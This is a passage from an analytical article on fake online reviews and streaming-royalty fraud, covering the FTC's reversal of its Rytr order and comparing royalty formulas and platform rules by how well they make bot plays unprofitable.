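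Two cases from autumn 2026 also included complaints about reviews, among other things. In October a court temporarily halted the business of Digital Forensics, a company that promised to help victims of sexual blackmail. *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026) reports that the allegations include deceptive review practices. *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that in November the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay that sum, without admitting liability, and to stop suppressing negative reviews. The sum also covers claims about delivery times and the origin of cotton, so it is a poor guide to what fake or hidden reviews cost a company.

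The cases so far are too recent to show whether the rule has reduced fake reviews. In them, the FTC has concentrated on companies that used the reviews. It had also tried to hold a toolmaker responsible, but then changed its mind.

### Who is responsible for a generated review?

Rytr sells an AI writing service that once had an option for generating testimonials and reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the service added specific details the user had never supplied, so any review a customer published would almost certainly be false. Some subscribers had produced hundreds of reviews and, in a few cases, tens of thousands. Rytr settled, and that December the FTC approved an order banning it from offering any service for generating reviews.

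A year later the agency withdrew the order, on the same day that it sent the ten warning letters. President Trump's AI Action Plan had told it to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that a supplier can be liable for a customer's deception in at least three situations, and argues that Rytr's conduct fitted none of them:

1. The supplier gives sellers marketing material that is itself deceptive. Rytr supplied a tool, and the complaint didn't identify any false review that a customer had actually used.
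2. The product is deceptive by nature. Rytr's could also write an honest first draft for a customer to edit.
3. The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will deceive people. The complaint showed that some users generated a great many reviews, but not that Rytr knew they would publish them.

The agency also found no evidence of substantial harm to consumers, which it needed to support a separate charge of unfairness. The order quotes an earlier dissent by Andrew Ferguson, who had since become the FTC's chairman. He said the original theory would equally condemn makers of pencils and typewriters.

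The strongest part of this reasoning is that the FTC had not shown that even one false review was published, and an unpublished review doesn't mislead shoppers. The pencil comparison is weaker, because a pencil doesn't add details its user never supplied, such as how well a blender crushes ice. It is also hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to need tens of thousands of reviews, and that volume might at least have given Rytr reason to ask. The commission's membership had changed since the original complaint, but the facts in the complaint had not, and Ferguson had voted against the order from the start.

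The decision leaves the 2024 rule in place, so a company that posts AI-generated reviews from invented customers still breaks it. The FTC says it will keep pursuing those who use AI to deceive. But a company that only makes the tool now faces less legal risk unless there is evidence that it knew what its customers were doing. Prosecutors made a similar distinction in Smith's case when they charged him but not the chief executive whose company supplied the songs, although emails in the indictment suggest that this executive knew far more about the intended use than the FTC alleged Rytr did.

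### Plays, clicks and reviews compared

| | Fake play | Fake ad view or click | Fake review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the money comes from | A pool of subscribers' fees | An advertiser's budget | Shoppers who trust the rating |
| Who loses | Other musicians and songwriters, a little each | The advertiser, or a company that refunds it, and honest sites | Misled shoppers and honest sellers |
| What a fake costs | Less than 0.1 cents | A small share of the cost of servers or apps | Almost nothing if invented; $11 in the example with a verified purchase |

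(The cost of a fake play assumes an account as busy as Smith's, with 636 plays a day, on a $12.99 subscription. Smith's family plans were cheaper.)

Advertisers have the clearest reason to pay for detection, because each one can compare what it spent with what it sold. That probably helps explain why advertising has auditors, public seller lists and verification companies. A musician who loses a dollar a year to bots has no such reason. Shoppers are in a similar position, since someone who buys a bad blender may never learn that the reviews were fake.

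A fake is profitable only if it earns more than it costs. Sellers on Amazon kept buying reviews at several dollars each because one review can influence many purchases. A fake play earns only a single payment of half a cent for a fraudster who wants only royalties. Streaming services would therefore not have to make fake plays nearly as expensive as verified purchases make fake reviews, because he would lose money if each play cost him even one cent.

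## Which royalty formulas make fake listening unprofitable?

A streaming service can make fake plays unprofitable by making bot accounts more expensive, or by changing the royalty formula so that extra plays from one account earn no extra money. Economists and computer scientists have worked out which formulas do this, but their results depend heavily on the assumption that the fraudster pays for his accounts.

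### The profit on one bot account

Let *c* be what a bot account costs each month, *n* the number of times it plays the fraudster's tracks, and *p* the pay per play. Under pro-rata payment:

**profit = n × p − c**

The account makes money once its number of plays (*n*) is greater than its cost (*c*) divided by the royalty per play (*p*). Smith expected each account to generate 636 plays a day at half a cent per play, or 19,080 plays and $95.40 in a 30-day month.

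His costs are less certain. The US Department of Justice's indictment gives the $1.3 million that he moved onto debit cards between about 2020 and 2023, but no price per account. That total is about $27,000 a month, or $2.70 a month per account if he had 10,000 accounts the whole time. With fewer accounts, each would have cost him more.

| | Family-plan account | Individual subscription |
|---|---|---|
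| Monthly cost | About $2.70 | $12.99 |
| Earnings from 19,080 plays | $95.40 | $95.40 |
| Profit | $92.70 | $82.41 |
| Plays needed to break even | 540 a month, or 18 a day | 2,598 a month, or 87 a day |

(The costs leave out the rented computers and the people who typed in account details.)

Smith's actual return was lower than the table suggests. He claimed to have earned $12 million between 2019 and February 2024, which averages about $194,000 a month, or roughly $7 for every dollar he put on the cards. Some accounts were probably idle or shut down, and his plays earned closer to 0.3 cents each. Even so, the services would have had to charge him about seven times as much to eliminate his profit through higher prices alone.

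The break-even point also depends on other subscribers. Let *f* be the average fee, *L* the average number of plays per subscriber, and α (alpha) the fraction of fees that the service pays out, roughly two thirds. The pay per play is then α × f ÷ L, so:

**break-even plays = (c ÷ f) × (L ÷ α)**

To break even, a bot account that costs the average subscription fee has to play 1.5 times as much music as the average subscriber, while one that costs a fifth of that fee has to play only 0.3 times as much. A service can therefore make full-price bots unprofitable by blocking unusually busy accounts, but a bot on a cheap family plan could still make money from about an hour of music a day.

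An account can play far more tracks than it needs to break even. *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2023) calculates that an account changing tracks every 30 seconds, day and night, could reach 89,280 plays in a month. At half a cent each, those plays would earn $446.

### Dividing each fee separately

Under user-centric payment, which divides each subscriber's fee separately, a bot that plays nothing but the fraudster's tracks sends him its whole fee, minus the service's cut:

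**maximum return = α × c**

Since α is less than 1, a fraudster loses money on every account, so opening more accounts increases the total loss. A $2.70 account returns at most $1.80 and a $12.99 account at most $8.66, whether the bot plays one track or 19,080.

This works only if the service divides what each account actually paid. If it credited every account with the same $8.66, a fraudster would make $5.96 on each family-plan account that cost $2.70.

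The new formula also has to apply to all the royalties. Suppose a service switched its recording royalties but kept paying songwriters pro-rata. If a fifth of Smith's half a cent per play was for songwriting, an account with 19,080 plays would still earn $19.08 in songwriting royalties, about seven times its cost. In the US, the public formula for mechanical royalties is pro-rata, so a service can't solve this just by renegotiating with record companies.

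### When the fraudster doesn't pay

**Hijacked accounts** cost the fraudster little or nothing, so user-centric payment no longer guarantees a loss. If a bot adds 19,080 plays a month to a hijacked $12.99 account whose owner plays 1,000 tracks, it makes 95 percent of the account's plays and the fraudster collects $8.23. Pro-rata would pay $95.40, so the user-centric formula still removes most of the income.

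But it also makes the theft easier to hide. If the owner has stopped listening and forgotten to cancel, a single fake play collects the full $8.66. Under pro-rata, a hijacker would need about 1,700 plays to earn as much, and that many would be easier to notice on an account that had been unused for months.

Paying with a stolen card has the same effect until the cardholder disputes the charge. The service then has to refund the fee, most of which it has already paid out as royalties unless it waits before paying them.

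Free trials are less of a problem if the service applies the formula strictly, because there is no fee to divide. Fake listening can become profitable again if the service pays artists for trial listeners anyway. Under pro-rata, a bot on a free trial can take money from paying subscribers' fees if the service counts all plays together.

**Free accounts with adverts** are harder to protect because their revenue grows with use. Suppose an account is served one advert for every six tracks, and advertisers pay $10 per thousand adverts. A bot that plays 19,080 tracks is then served 3,180 adverts, which bring in $31.80. If two thirds of that goes to royalties, the bot earns $21.20 from an account that cost nothing. User-centric payment doesn't help much here, because the bot generated the revenue being divided, at the advertisers' expense.

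**Money launderers** might accept a loss. Someone with $100,000 from a crime could spend it on full-price subscriptions and get about $67,000 back as royalties, which look like legitimate income. A singer who wants to appear popular might also accept a loss as an advertising cost.

### Capping the paid plays

A service could keep pro-rata payment but limit how many plays it pays for on each account. With a cap of 1,000 plays a month, a bot earns at most $5 at half a cent per play. Its operator would lose $7.99 on an individual subscription but still make $2.30 on a $2.70 account. The cap would have to be below 540 plays to make the cheaper account unprofitable.

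In *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms*, Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2025) suggest capping the plays counted from each account and scaling down any excess in proportion. With a cap of 1,000 plays a month, if a subscriber plays 4,000 tracks, including 1,000 by one band, the service would credit the band with 250 plays. They also show that user-centric payment needs no cap, because it divides each account's fee by artists' shares of that account's plays, which scaling doesn't change.

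Applied to the small service described earlier, with 100 real subscribers and five bots, the cap works just as well as user-centric payment:

| | Pro-rata | Cap of 1,000 plays | User-centric |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faker's recording royalties | $210 | $35 | $35 |
| His profit after $64.95 in fees | $145.05 | −$29.95 | −$29.95 |
| All genuine artists together | $525 | $700 | $700 |

The results match because the average subscriber in that example plays 1,000 tracks, so a capped bot counts as one ordinary listener. If the average were 300, each bot would count as more than three listeners and make a profit even at full price. A cap therefore has to stay close to the average number of plays, but a low cap reduces the pay of musicians whose real fans listen all day.

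### What counts as a manipulation-proof formula?

In *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms*, the computer scientists Abheek Ghosh, Tzeh Yuan Neoh, Nicholas Teh and Giannis Tyrovolas set out requirements, or axioms, that a formula must meet in every possible case. Three of them concern manipulation:

- **Fraud-proofness:** adding *k* bot accounts raises the combined pay of any group of artists by no more than *k* subscription fees.
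- **Bribery-proofness:** if *k* existing subscribers change what they play, the combined pay of any group of artists rises by no more than *k* fees.
- **Sybil-proofness:** artists can't raise their combined pay by splitting into several names or merging, as long as each subscriber plays them the same amount in total.

Bribery matters when a service makes new accounts hard to open, because a fraudster can still pay real subscribers to play his tracks. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero had proposed a similar test, click-fraud-proofness, which limits how much one subscriber can change any one artist's pay. Ghosh and colleagues extend it to groups of artists. Without that extension, a formula could limit each artist's gain to one subscription fee and still let a fraudster with a hundred invented artists collect a hundred fees from one bot.

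The researchers compared pro-rata and user-centric payment with two other formulas. The first, described in *The Shapley index for music streaming platforms* (2024), divides each subscriber's fee equally among all the artists they played, regardless of how often they played each one. The second is ScaledUserProp, which the researchers created.

| | Pro-rata | User-centric | Equal split | ScaledUserProp |
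|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud-proof | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bribery-proof | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sybil-proof | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The equal split fails the third test because a musician can get a bigger share by releasing music under more names. If a fan plays two artists, each gets half her fee. If one of them splits his music between two names and she plays both, he gets two thirds. Generated music would make this trick very easy, since a fraudster could fill a playlist with hundreds of invented artists. If a real subscriber left that playlist on for one evening, each invented artist it played would get as much of her fee as her favourite band.

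Under a stronger version of Sybil-proofness, it makes no difference which subscribers the plays come from. Ghosh and colleagues prove that pro-rata is the only formula that meets this standard while treating all artists alike, so any service that wants this property has to accept that bots can be profitable.

### Why the culprits are hard to find under pro-rata

Ghosh and colleagues also ask whether a service could keep pro-rata and look for the artists who gain most from suspicious accounts. The service would score every group of artists by finding the set of accounts whose removal would cost the group the most money, after subtracting those accounts' fees. A high score means the group earns far more from some of its listeners than those listeners pay.

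Checking artists one at a time isn't enough, because a fraudster can spread fake plays across several artists. Checking groups of any size would also pick up legitimate artists with devoted fans. The researchers therefore look for the highest-scoring group of limited size. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

The proof is about the hardest cases, so a service might still find most real frauds with approximate methods. The service also has evidence that isn't in the model, such as payment details and internet addresses. The result is a better argument against relying only on play counts than against detection in general. Under user-centric payment, no account brings in more than it pays, so there are no groups with this kind of profit to look for.

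### A compromise: ScaledUserProp

User-centric payment makes some plays worth far more than others. If a subscriber plays one track all month, that track gets her entire contribution. ScaledUserProp reduces these differences by letting busy accounts direct more money than quiet ones, but never more than their own fee:

**amount an account directs to artists = the smaller of (g × its plays) and its fee**

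The service sets *g* so that the total equals the share of fees it has agreed to pay out. It then divides each account's amount among the tracks that account played. If four subscribers pay $10 each and the service pays out 70 percent, or $28, *g* is 2 cents.

| Plays by the account | Pro-rata | User-centric | ScaledUserProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.70 | $7.00 | $2.00 |
| 300 | $2.10 | $7.00 | $6.00 |
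| 600 | $4.20 | $7.00 | $10.00 |
| 3,000 | $21.00 | $7.00 | $10.00 |

Under user-centric payment, a play by the subscriber who listens least is worth 30 times as much as a play by the one who listens most. ScaledUserProp reduces that ratio to six. When no account plays more than 1 ÷ α times the average, ScaledUserProp gives exactly the same result as pro-rata. A full-price bot starts to make a profit under pro-rata at that same threshold, so ScaledUserProp begins limiting an account's influence at the point where fraud would become profitable.

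However, the protection is weaker than under user-centric payment. If the account with 3,000 plays is a bot, it gets back its whole $10 fee, whereas user-centric payment would return $7. The fraudster breaks even before other costs, and a launderer could recover all his money. Genuine artists lose $3, sharing $18 instead of $21, because the bot adds $7 to the pool and takes out $10.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the formulas on listening histories from about 583,000 people, covering 439,000 artists and 27 billion plays. They compared the artists with the highest and lowest pay per play. Of the three fraud-proof formulas, ScaledUserProp produced the most even rates, especially when the service kept a larger cut, and the equal split produced the least even rates. Most of the improvement came from lowering the highest rates, while the bottom 100 artists gained only gradually.

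In simulations with 10,000 listeners and 1,000 artists, ScaledUserProp again did best, but user-centric payment and the equal split gave nearly identical results. The simulated listeners chose artists at random, so no artist attracted mainly heavy or light listeners, although some real artists do.

These experiments measure fairness by how similar artists' pay per play is. Pro-rata scores perfectly by definition, and someone who thinks each subscriber's money should go to the artists she plays would use a different measure. But the researchers also prove that no formula can be fraud-proof if it keeps the ratio between the highest and lowest pay per play below a fixed limit, however high. Extra plays by a bot earn nothing only if plays from busy accounts are worth less than plays from quiet ones.

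### Can pro-rata defend itself?

Yu (2026) gives the most direct defence of pro-rata in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*. He argues that the axioms are too strict because they allow a bot unlimited plays, while a real service would remove the most obvious ones. In his model, artists can buy bots that each cost more than a subscription and make a fixed number of plays without being caught.

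If the number of plays a bot can get away with is low enough, no artist gains by cheating. For an artist with almost no real listeners, the limit is the average subscriber's plays multiplied by the bot's cost in subscription fees, divided by α. If the average subscriber plays 1,000 tracks, a bot costs 1.2 fees, and α is two thirds, cheating is profitable only if a bot can get away with more than 1,800 plays.

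Above that limit, artists do cheat, but Yu proves that the total stays bounded. Every fake play lowers the pay per play, until another bot is no longer worth buying. He also proposes a mixture in which the service pays part of the money pro-rata and the rest user-centrically. His formulas give these results for the same example:

| Undetected plays per bot | Highest possible share of fake plays | Largest pro-rata part that prevents fraud |
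|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 0% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 47% | 53% |
| 19,080 (Smith's rate) | 96% | 4% |

The bound is not very reassuring, because at Smith's rate it would allow more bots than real subscribers. Yu's argument supports pro-rata only where detection already works well. The service also has to know how many fake plays its detectors miss before it can choose a safe mixture.

The model also doesn't cover Smith's cheapest accounts, because it assumes that each bot costs more than the normal fee, and Smith used discounted family plans. Yu suggests identity checks to raise the cost of a bot. Paying artists a smaller fraction of the fees would also discourage fraud in the model, but honest musicians would earn less too.

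Yu adds that fraud can make the outcome fairer, because the cheaters are the artists with the fewest real listeners and their gains come partly from stars. This follows from his definition of fairness, which is based only on the worst-off artist. An unknown musician who refuses to cheat would still lose royalties to those who do.

Yu criticises another change to pro-rata, a minimum number of plays before a track earns anything, as do Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero. Spotify's minimum is 1,000 plays a year. Yu shows that artists who already cheat may buy more fake plays to reach the minimum, at least if it is only slightly above the number they would otherwise have. At his 2017 rate of 661,440 plays a day, Smith could have got about 241,000 songs to the minimum in a year on one service, or about 60,000 songs on each of four. The rule would have limited how thinly he could spread his plays,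 but would not necessarily have reduced his income.

A minimum on an artist's total plays can also hurt honest artists. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero give the example of an artist who earns nothing from 800 plays, although they come from two subscribers who listen to nobody else and subscribe only for her. The researchers suggest applying a minimum to each subscriber's plays of an artist instead. That would be fairer to small artists but would not protect much against fraud, because a bot could meet the minimum by playing fewer artists more often.

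### Who gains and loses among honest artists?

Switching to user-centric payment changes royalties for everyone, including musicians who have never had a fake play. It shifts money from artists whose fans listen a lot to artists whose fans listen less. Meyn and colleagues, cited by Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, used data from 3,326 people to estimate that the switch would move nearly €170 million a year at Spotify, mostly from mainstream to niche genres.

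That is under 2 percent of what Spotify paid out in 2025. If fake plays are as rare as Apple reports, at less than 0.5 percent, the switch would move more money between honest artists than it would save from fraudsters. If Deezer's 8 percent is typical, fraud is the larger problem. (The €170 million stays with musicians either way, while money paid to bots does not.)

In *Revenue-Sharing Allocation Strategies for Two-Sided Media Platforms*, Alaei, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) compared pro-rata with user-centric payment and found that both the service and the artists can prefer pro-rata, even though it makes light listeners subsidise heavy ones. If a star is especially popular with heavy listeners, user-centric payment might not pay her enough to stay, and the service could become unprofitable without her.

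Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero use a similar threat to argue for user-centric payment. Suppose two subscribers each contribute $7. One plays only a folk singer, 10 times, and the other plays only a rapper, 90 times. Pro-rata pays the singer $1.40 and the rapper $12.60, so the singer would earn more if she left and took her one fan with her. User-centric payment gives each artist $7, so neither has a reason to leave. Which threat matters more depends on whether a service's most valuable artists have heavy or light listeners, which can't be determined from theory.

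Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero prove that, among formulas that meet two basic requirements, only pro-rata treats all plays as equal and only user-centric payment gives all subscribers equal influence. Supporters of pro-rata object that a play shouldn't be worth more just because the listener plays little else. Supporters of user-centric payment reply that this listener paid the same fee as everybody else, and that pro-rata gives part of it to artists she has never heard.

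The same economists have since found evidence in favor of pro-rata. *Monotonicity in streaming problems* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2026) tests whether pay changes sensibly when play counts change. Pro-rata passed all five tests, and user-centric payment passed only one. For example, under user-centric payment, if a subscriber plays two artists five times each, each gets half her fee. If she instead plays the first 10 times and the second 90 times, the first artist's plays double but his share falls to a tenth.

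This makes sense if the aim is to follow each listener's preferences, since his share of her listening has fallen from half to a tenth, though it looks odd if the aim is to reward plays. Passing all five tests isn't a strong recommendation either, because a formula that pays every artist the same amount, regardless of plays, also passes them, and a fraudster could exploit it by inventing a hundred thousand artists.

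Administrative cost is now a weaker objection to dividing each subscriber's fee separately. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero accept that pro-rata made sense when services lacked the technology to do this, but say services now have it. Services already record what each account plays. Payments would be harder to check, because an artist could no longer calculate her share from her own plays and the service's total. She would have to trust figures based on millions of private listening histories, or have an auditor examine them.

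### How each formula handles each attack

The amounts below are monthly profits for an account with 19,080 fake plays at half a cent each, where the service pays out two thirds of its revenue. The hijacked account has a $12.99 fee, which the hijacker doesn't pay, and its owner also plays 1,000 tracks. For ScaledUserProp, the limit on each account is the fee actually paid for it.

| Formula | Bot at $12.99 | Bot at $2.70 | Hijacked account | Free account with adverts | Using more artist names | Launderer's return on $100 of full-price fees |
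|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata | $82.41 | $92.70 | $95.40 | Profit grows with plays | No extra pay | $734 |
| Pro-rata, capped at 1,000 plays | −$7.99 | $2.30 | $4.75 | Profit, but only on 1,000 plays | No extra pay | $38 |
| User-centric | −$4.33 | −$0.90 | $8.23 | Profit grows with adverts | No extra pay | $67 |
| Equal split | −$4.33 | −$0.90 | Up to $8.66 | Profit grows with adverts | Extra pay | $67 |
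| ScaledUserProp | $0 at best | $0 at best | Up to $12.34 | Outside the model | No extra pay | Up to $100 |

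## Which payout rules have held up in practice?

Most streaming services have kept pro-rata payment and added rules such as minimums, charges, caps and refusals to pay. None has shown, with figures outsiders can check, that its rules reduced fake streaming overall. Two narrower cases provide better evidence. The MLC stopped paying Smith because of suspicions that turned out to be right, and Amazon changed how it pays e-book authors, with results that readers could see.

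| Rule | Since | Evidence that it reduces fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify: no recording royalties below 1,000 plays a year | April 2024 | Untested |
| Spotify: €10 a month for each track with flagrant fake streaming | April 2024 | Untested |
| Apple Music: penalty as a percentage of the royalties on fake plays | 2022, doubled in 2026 | Apple's own figures, which show little fraud but not why |
| Deezer: artist-centric payment, with a cap on each subscriber's plays | Late 2023 | Untested |
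| Deezer: no pay for detected fake plays | In force throughout 2025 | Deezer's own figures |
| Deezer: removal of AI tracks used for fraud | July 2026 | Untested |
| Tidal: no pay for fully AI-generated tracks | In force by October 2026 | Untested |
| SoundCloud: user-centric payment for some artists | April 2021 | Untested |
| Amazon: pay per page instead of per borrowed book | July 2015 | Outside evidence that it ended one trick and encouraged others |
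| The MLC: withholding songwriting royalties | 2023 in Smith's case | Outside evidence from one case |
| Distributors: freezing accounts and removing music | Varies | Untested, with outside evidence of mistakes |

("Untested" means that there are no public results for fraud. Some of these rules may work well.)

### Spotify's minimum of 1,000 plays

A track now needs at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months to earn recording royalties on Spotify. Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility* also requires a minimum number of different listeners, which Spotify keeps secret so that nobody can aim for it. A paper by Germany's association of independent music companies, available from the music information centre miz, puts the minimum at 50.

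Each recording has to qualify separately, and Spotify never pays for plays from before the month a track qualifies. If a track gets 750 plays in its first month and 500 in its second, it earns royalties only on the 500.

According to Spotify, tracks below the minimum had been earning an average of 3 cents a month each, and together about 0.5 percent of royalties, or tens of millions of dollars a year. Spotify now divides that money among the tracks above the minimum, so an artist who earns $10,000 a year from such tracks gains about $50. In 2023, CREATe, a copyright research centre, discussed the plan as a way of redistributing a fixed pool.

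None of this measures fraud, because many of the tracks that lost their royalties were presumably real music that few people played. Spotify says the rule discourages schemes that earn small amounts on each of many recordings, but doesn't say how many such schemes the rule has stopped.

The rule would have inconvenienced Smith without stopping him, since even at his 2017 rate he could have brought roughly 241,000 tracks to the minimum on a single service. By 2024 he was claiming 4 billion plays in about five years. Divided evenly among four services, that is 200 million a year on each, enough for 200,000 tracks. If he had 500,000 songs, each was getting only about 400 plays a year on Spotify, so he would have had to concentrate his plays on fewer songs. But a track at the minimum still gets fewer than three plays a day, which is ordinary for an obscure song.

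The listener minimum would not have stopped a man with up to 10,000 accounts. It might have stopped the Danish executive, at least at first. He had 20 accounts on Spotify, so if the minimum is 50, none of his 689 tracks could have qualified on his bots' plays alone. But he could have afforded the 30 more subscriptions needed to reach 50, which would cost about $390 a month at today's US price.

For honest artists the loss is small but uneven. A track with 999 plays would have earned about $3 at 0.3 cents a play. An album of 12 tracks with 900 plays each loses about $32, while a single with the same 10,800 plays can earn royalties. Spotify points out that such small sums often never reached the artist, because distributors typically charge $1 to $20 for a withdrawal and set a minimum withdrawal of $2 to $50. This is a good answer for somebody with one unpopular track, but it is less convincing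 for a musician with a large back catalogue, whose small sums might have added up to enough to withdraw.

The minimum doesn't apply to songwriting royalties, so honest songwriters still earn a little from unpopular songs, but so do fraudsters who own the songs their bots play.

### Spotify's charge for flagrant fakes

At the same time as the minimum, Spotify introduced a charge for artificial streaming, which the distributor FUGA puts at €10 per track per month. Spotify's *Artificial streaming and paid 3rd-party services that guarantee streams* says the charge applies only to tracks with very high rates of artificial streaming. Sepulchral Silence's *Spotify Penalties* and Random Sounds' *What happens when Spotify fines a track for artificial streaming*, both from smaller distributors, say that more than 90 percent of a track's plays must be fake before the charge applies.

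A flat charge hurts most where each track earns least. Let *e* be a track's monthly royalties, *F* the charge and *q* the chance that Spotify catches the track in a given month. A caught track earns nothing and costs its owner *F*, so on average:

**profit per track = (1 − q) × e − q × F**

The track loses money once *q* is greater than *e* ÷ (*e* + *F*). With the charge at $10, the figure Random Sounds uses, and royalties of 0.3 cents a play, the results are:

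| Fake plays a month | Royalties | Chance of being caught that makes the track unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| 83 (1,000 a year) | $0.25 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | $3 | 23% |
| 10,000 | $30 | 75% |
| 100,000 | $300 | 97% |

(The cost of the bot accounts would lower all four percentages.)

The 1,000-play minimum and the charge are a sensible design because both give a fraudster reason to put more plays on fewer tracks, where they are easier to notice. If Smith had kept 60,000 tracks just above the minimum on Spotify, they would have earned about $15,000 a month. If Spotify had caught only 5 percent of those tracks each month, the charges would have been $30,000 a month.

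But this depends on that 5 percent, and services kept paying for many of Smith's songs long after the first warnings. FUGA also says that Spotify imposes the charge when it detects fake plays "at scale", so tracks with only 83 plays a month might escape it. A track with enough real listeners would also escape it, because 80 percent fake plays, for example, is below the reported threshold.

Spotify charges the distributor, which passes the charge on to its customer. FUGA deducts it from the next royalty payment, and TuneCore takes it from the customer's balance or the payment method on file. The distributor may have to pay if a fraudster registered with a false name and a prepaid card and has already withdrawn his royalties.

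That may be partly intentional, since Spotify expects the charge to deter distributors from continuing to work with known bad actors. A distributor that pays for its customers' fraud has a reason to find out who they are. Nobody seems to have had that reason when Smith moved from one distributor to another. The distributor can also protect itself more cheaply by dropping any customer whose track appears in Spotify's monthly report, guilty or not.

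### Apple Music's percentage

Apple Music's penalty for fake plays grows with the size of the fraud because it is a percentage of the associated royalties. The rate started at 5 to 25 percent in 2022. RouteNote reports that Apple doubled it to 10 to 50 percent in 2026, so fake plays worth $1 million in royalties could bring a penalty of up to $500,000. According to *Apple Music is cracking down on streaming fraud* in A Journal of Musical Things, Apple charges the penalty to distributors, and it also removes the fake plays from its counts and charts, takes back the royalties and returns them to the pool.

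Spreading plays over more tracks doesn't change a percentage. If *r* is the penalty rate, faking plays stops being profitable when Apple catches more than 1 ÷ (1 + *r*) of them. At the old maximum rate of 25 percent, Apple had to catch 80 percent of the fake plays. At the new maximum it has to catch 67 percent, or about 57 percent if the fraudster also spends a seventh of his income on accounts, as Smith roughly did. Doubling the penalty therefore helps, but Apple still has to find most of the fakes. (In practice it could do better than this, because finding some of a fraudster's plays may lead it to all his accounts.)

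Ross reports that the fake plays Apple found in 2025 were worth about $17 million. Penalties of 10 to 50 percent of that sum would total $1.7 million to $8.5 million.

Apple's Oliver Schusser calls manipulation on the service "already incredibly low", as A Journal of Musical Things reports, and the company puts it below 0.5 percent of listening. That figure can include only manipulation that Apple recognised, and it doesn't show whether the penalty kept manipulation low. Detected fraud falls when people give up or learn to hide it better. An outside auditor could help tell these apart by planting test bots before and after a change in the penalty and checking how many Apple catches.

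A percentage penalty hurts a wrongly accused small artist less than a flat fee does. At Apple's average of about 0.85 cents a play, 900 fake plays are worth $7.65, so the largest penalty would be less than $4. Spotify charges €10 whether a flagged track had 900 fake plays or 900,000.

### Deezer's cap and its removals

In late 2023, Deezer began to introduce a new payout formula, which it calls artist-centric payment. It developed the formula with Universal Music and tried it first in France. Royalties still come from a common pool, but plays count double for an artist who gets at least 1,000 plays a month from at least 500 people. They also count double when a listener deliberately looks for a track instead of accepting a recommendation. Deezer pays nothing for noise recordings, and it caps each subscriber's influence at 1,000 plays a month.

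A cap of that size makes a bot unprofitable on a full-price subscription but not necessarily on a cheaper family plan, as the earlier profit calculation showed. The double weighting could undo some of the protection. A bot with 1,000 paid plays at half a cent earns $5, or up to $10 if its plays count double. If the two bonuses multiply, it could earn up to $20, which is more than the $12.99 subscription price. The real gain would be smaller because many genuine plays also count double, which lowers the value of each unit. The 500-listener requirement would have kept the Danish executive, who had 69 accounts, from getting the artist bonus, but not Smith, who had thousands.

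The cap costs honest musicians money if their fans listen a lot. A subscriber reaches 1,000 plays in a month by listening to about 33 songs a day, which takes just under two hours. Deezer's published fraud figures cover the whole catalogue and don't separate the effect of the cap from that of the company's fraud detectors.

Refusing to pay for detected fake plays is simpler. Deezer excludes them from the royalty calculation, whether or not the track is AI-generated. If its detectors are right, those plays take no royalties from other musicians. This doesn't seem to have stopped people from trying, since Deezer still counted 8 percent of plays in 2025 as fraudulent. Some of them may want popularity more than royalties, or may run the same bots on several services. Deezer may also miss enough fake plays to keep the fraud profitable.

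In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would also take down AI tracks that are used for fraud or that nobody has played for six months. Removing a track that a fraudster's bots play costs him its future royalties and the price of a replacement, while removing an unplayed track costs him nothing. At the minimum payment in Smith's 2019 contract, a song cost between 20 cents and $2, so at 0.3 cents a play it paid for itself after 67 to 667 plays. Generating a song has become much easier since then. Removal will therefore hurt fraudsters mainly if it happens quickly, or if Deezer also blocks the uploader.

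The decision also doesn't address most of the problem, because most of the fake plays Deezer detects go to music it doesn't recognise as AI-generated. An honest person who releases an AI-generated song could also lose the song if somebody else's bots play it. The rule is too recent to have produced results.

### Tidal and SoundCloud

Tidal pays nothing for fully AI-generated tracks, whether the listeners are real or fake. Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, calls this the most aggressive financial policy among the large services. Spotify still pays its standard royalties on genuine plays of such music.

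Tidal's rule would have removed the income from most of Smith's songs if its software had recognised them as AI-generated. But the rule depends entirely on an audio detector, and in the tests described earlier, changing the pitch or tempo fooled several detectors. It would have done nothing about the Danish tracks. It also takes money from people whose AI-generated songs have real fans. Whether that is fair depends on what one thinks of AI music, but a better detector would not prevent it.

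SoundCloud came closest to adopting the formula that economists recommend for countering bots. In April 2021 it introduced "fan-powered royalties", a form of user-centric payment, for independent artists it pays directly. Warner Music joined in 2022. But the formula gives much less protection on free accounts than on paid ones, and SoundCloud has a large free tier.

The research company MIDiA used SoundCloud's data to study how the change affected honest artists' pay, but it did not examine fake plays. SoundCloud's formula has a better theoretical basis than any other rule here, but nobody outside the company can say how the change affected fraud without fraud figures from before and after April 2021.

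### What happened when Amazon paid by the page

Amazon's Kindle Unlimited has a longer history of changing what it pays for. Subscribers pay a monthly fee, $9.99 in the US when the service launched in 2014, to read as many of the included e-books as they like. Amazon pays the authors from a monthly fund. At first, a book earned a fixed share of the fund, roughly $1.30, whenever someone borrowed it and read past the first 10 percent. A 20-page pamphlet therefore earned as much after two pages as a 400-page novel did after 40. Writers responded by publishing very short books and cutting novels into instalments, just as people on Spotify cut rain sounds into 30-second tracks.

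On 1 July 2015 Amazon began paying authors for each page read. Each author received a share of the fund equal to her share of all the pages subscribers read, a pro-rata formula based on pages instead of plays. The rate was about half a cent a page, so short books lost their advantage: the pamphlet now earned 10 cents and the novel $2.

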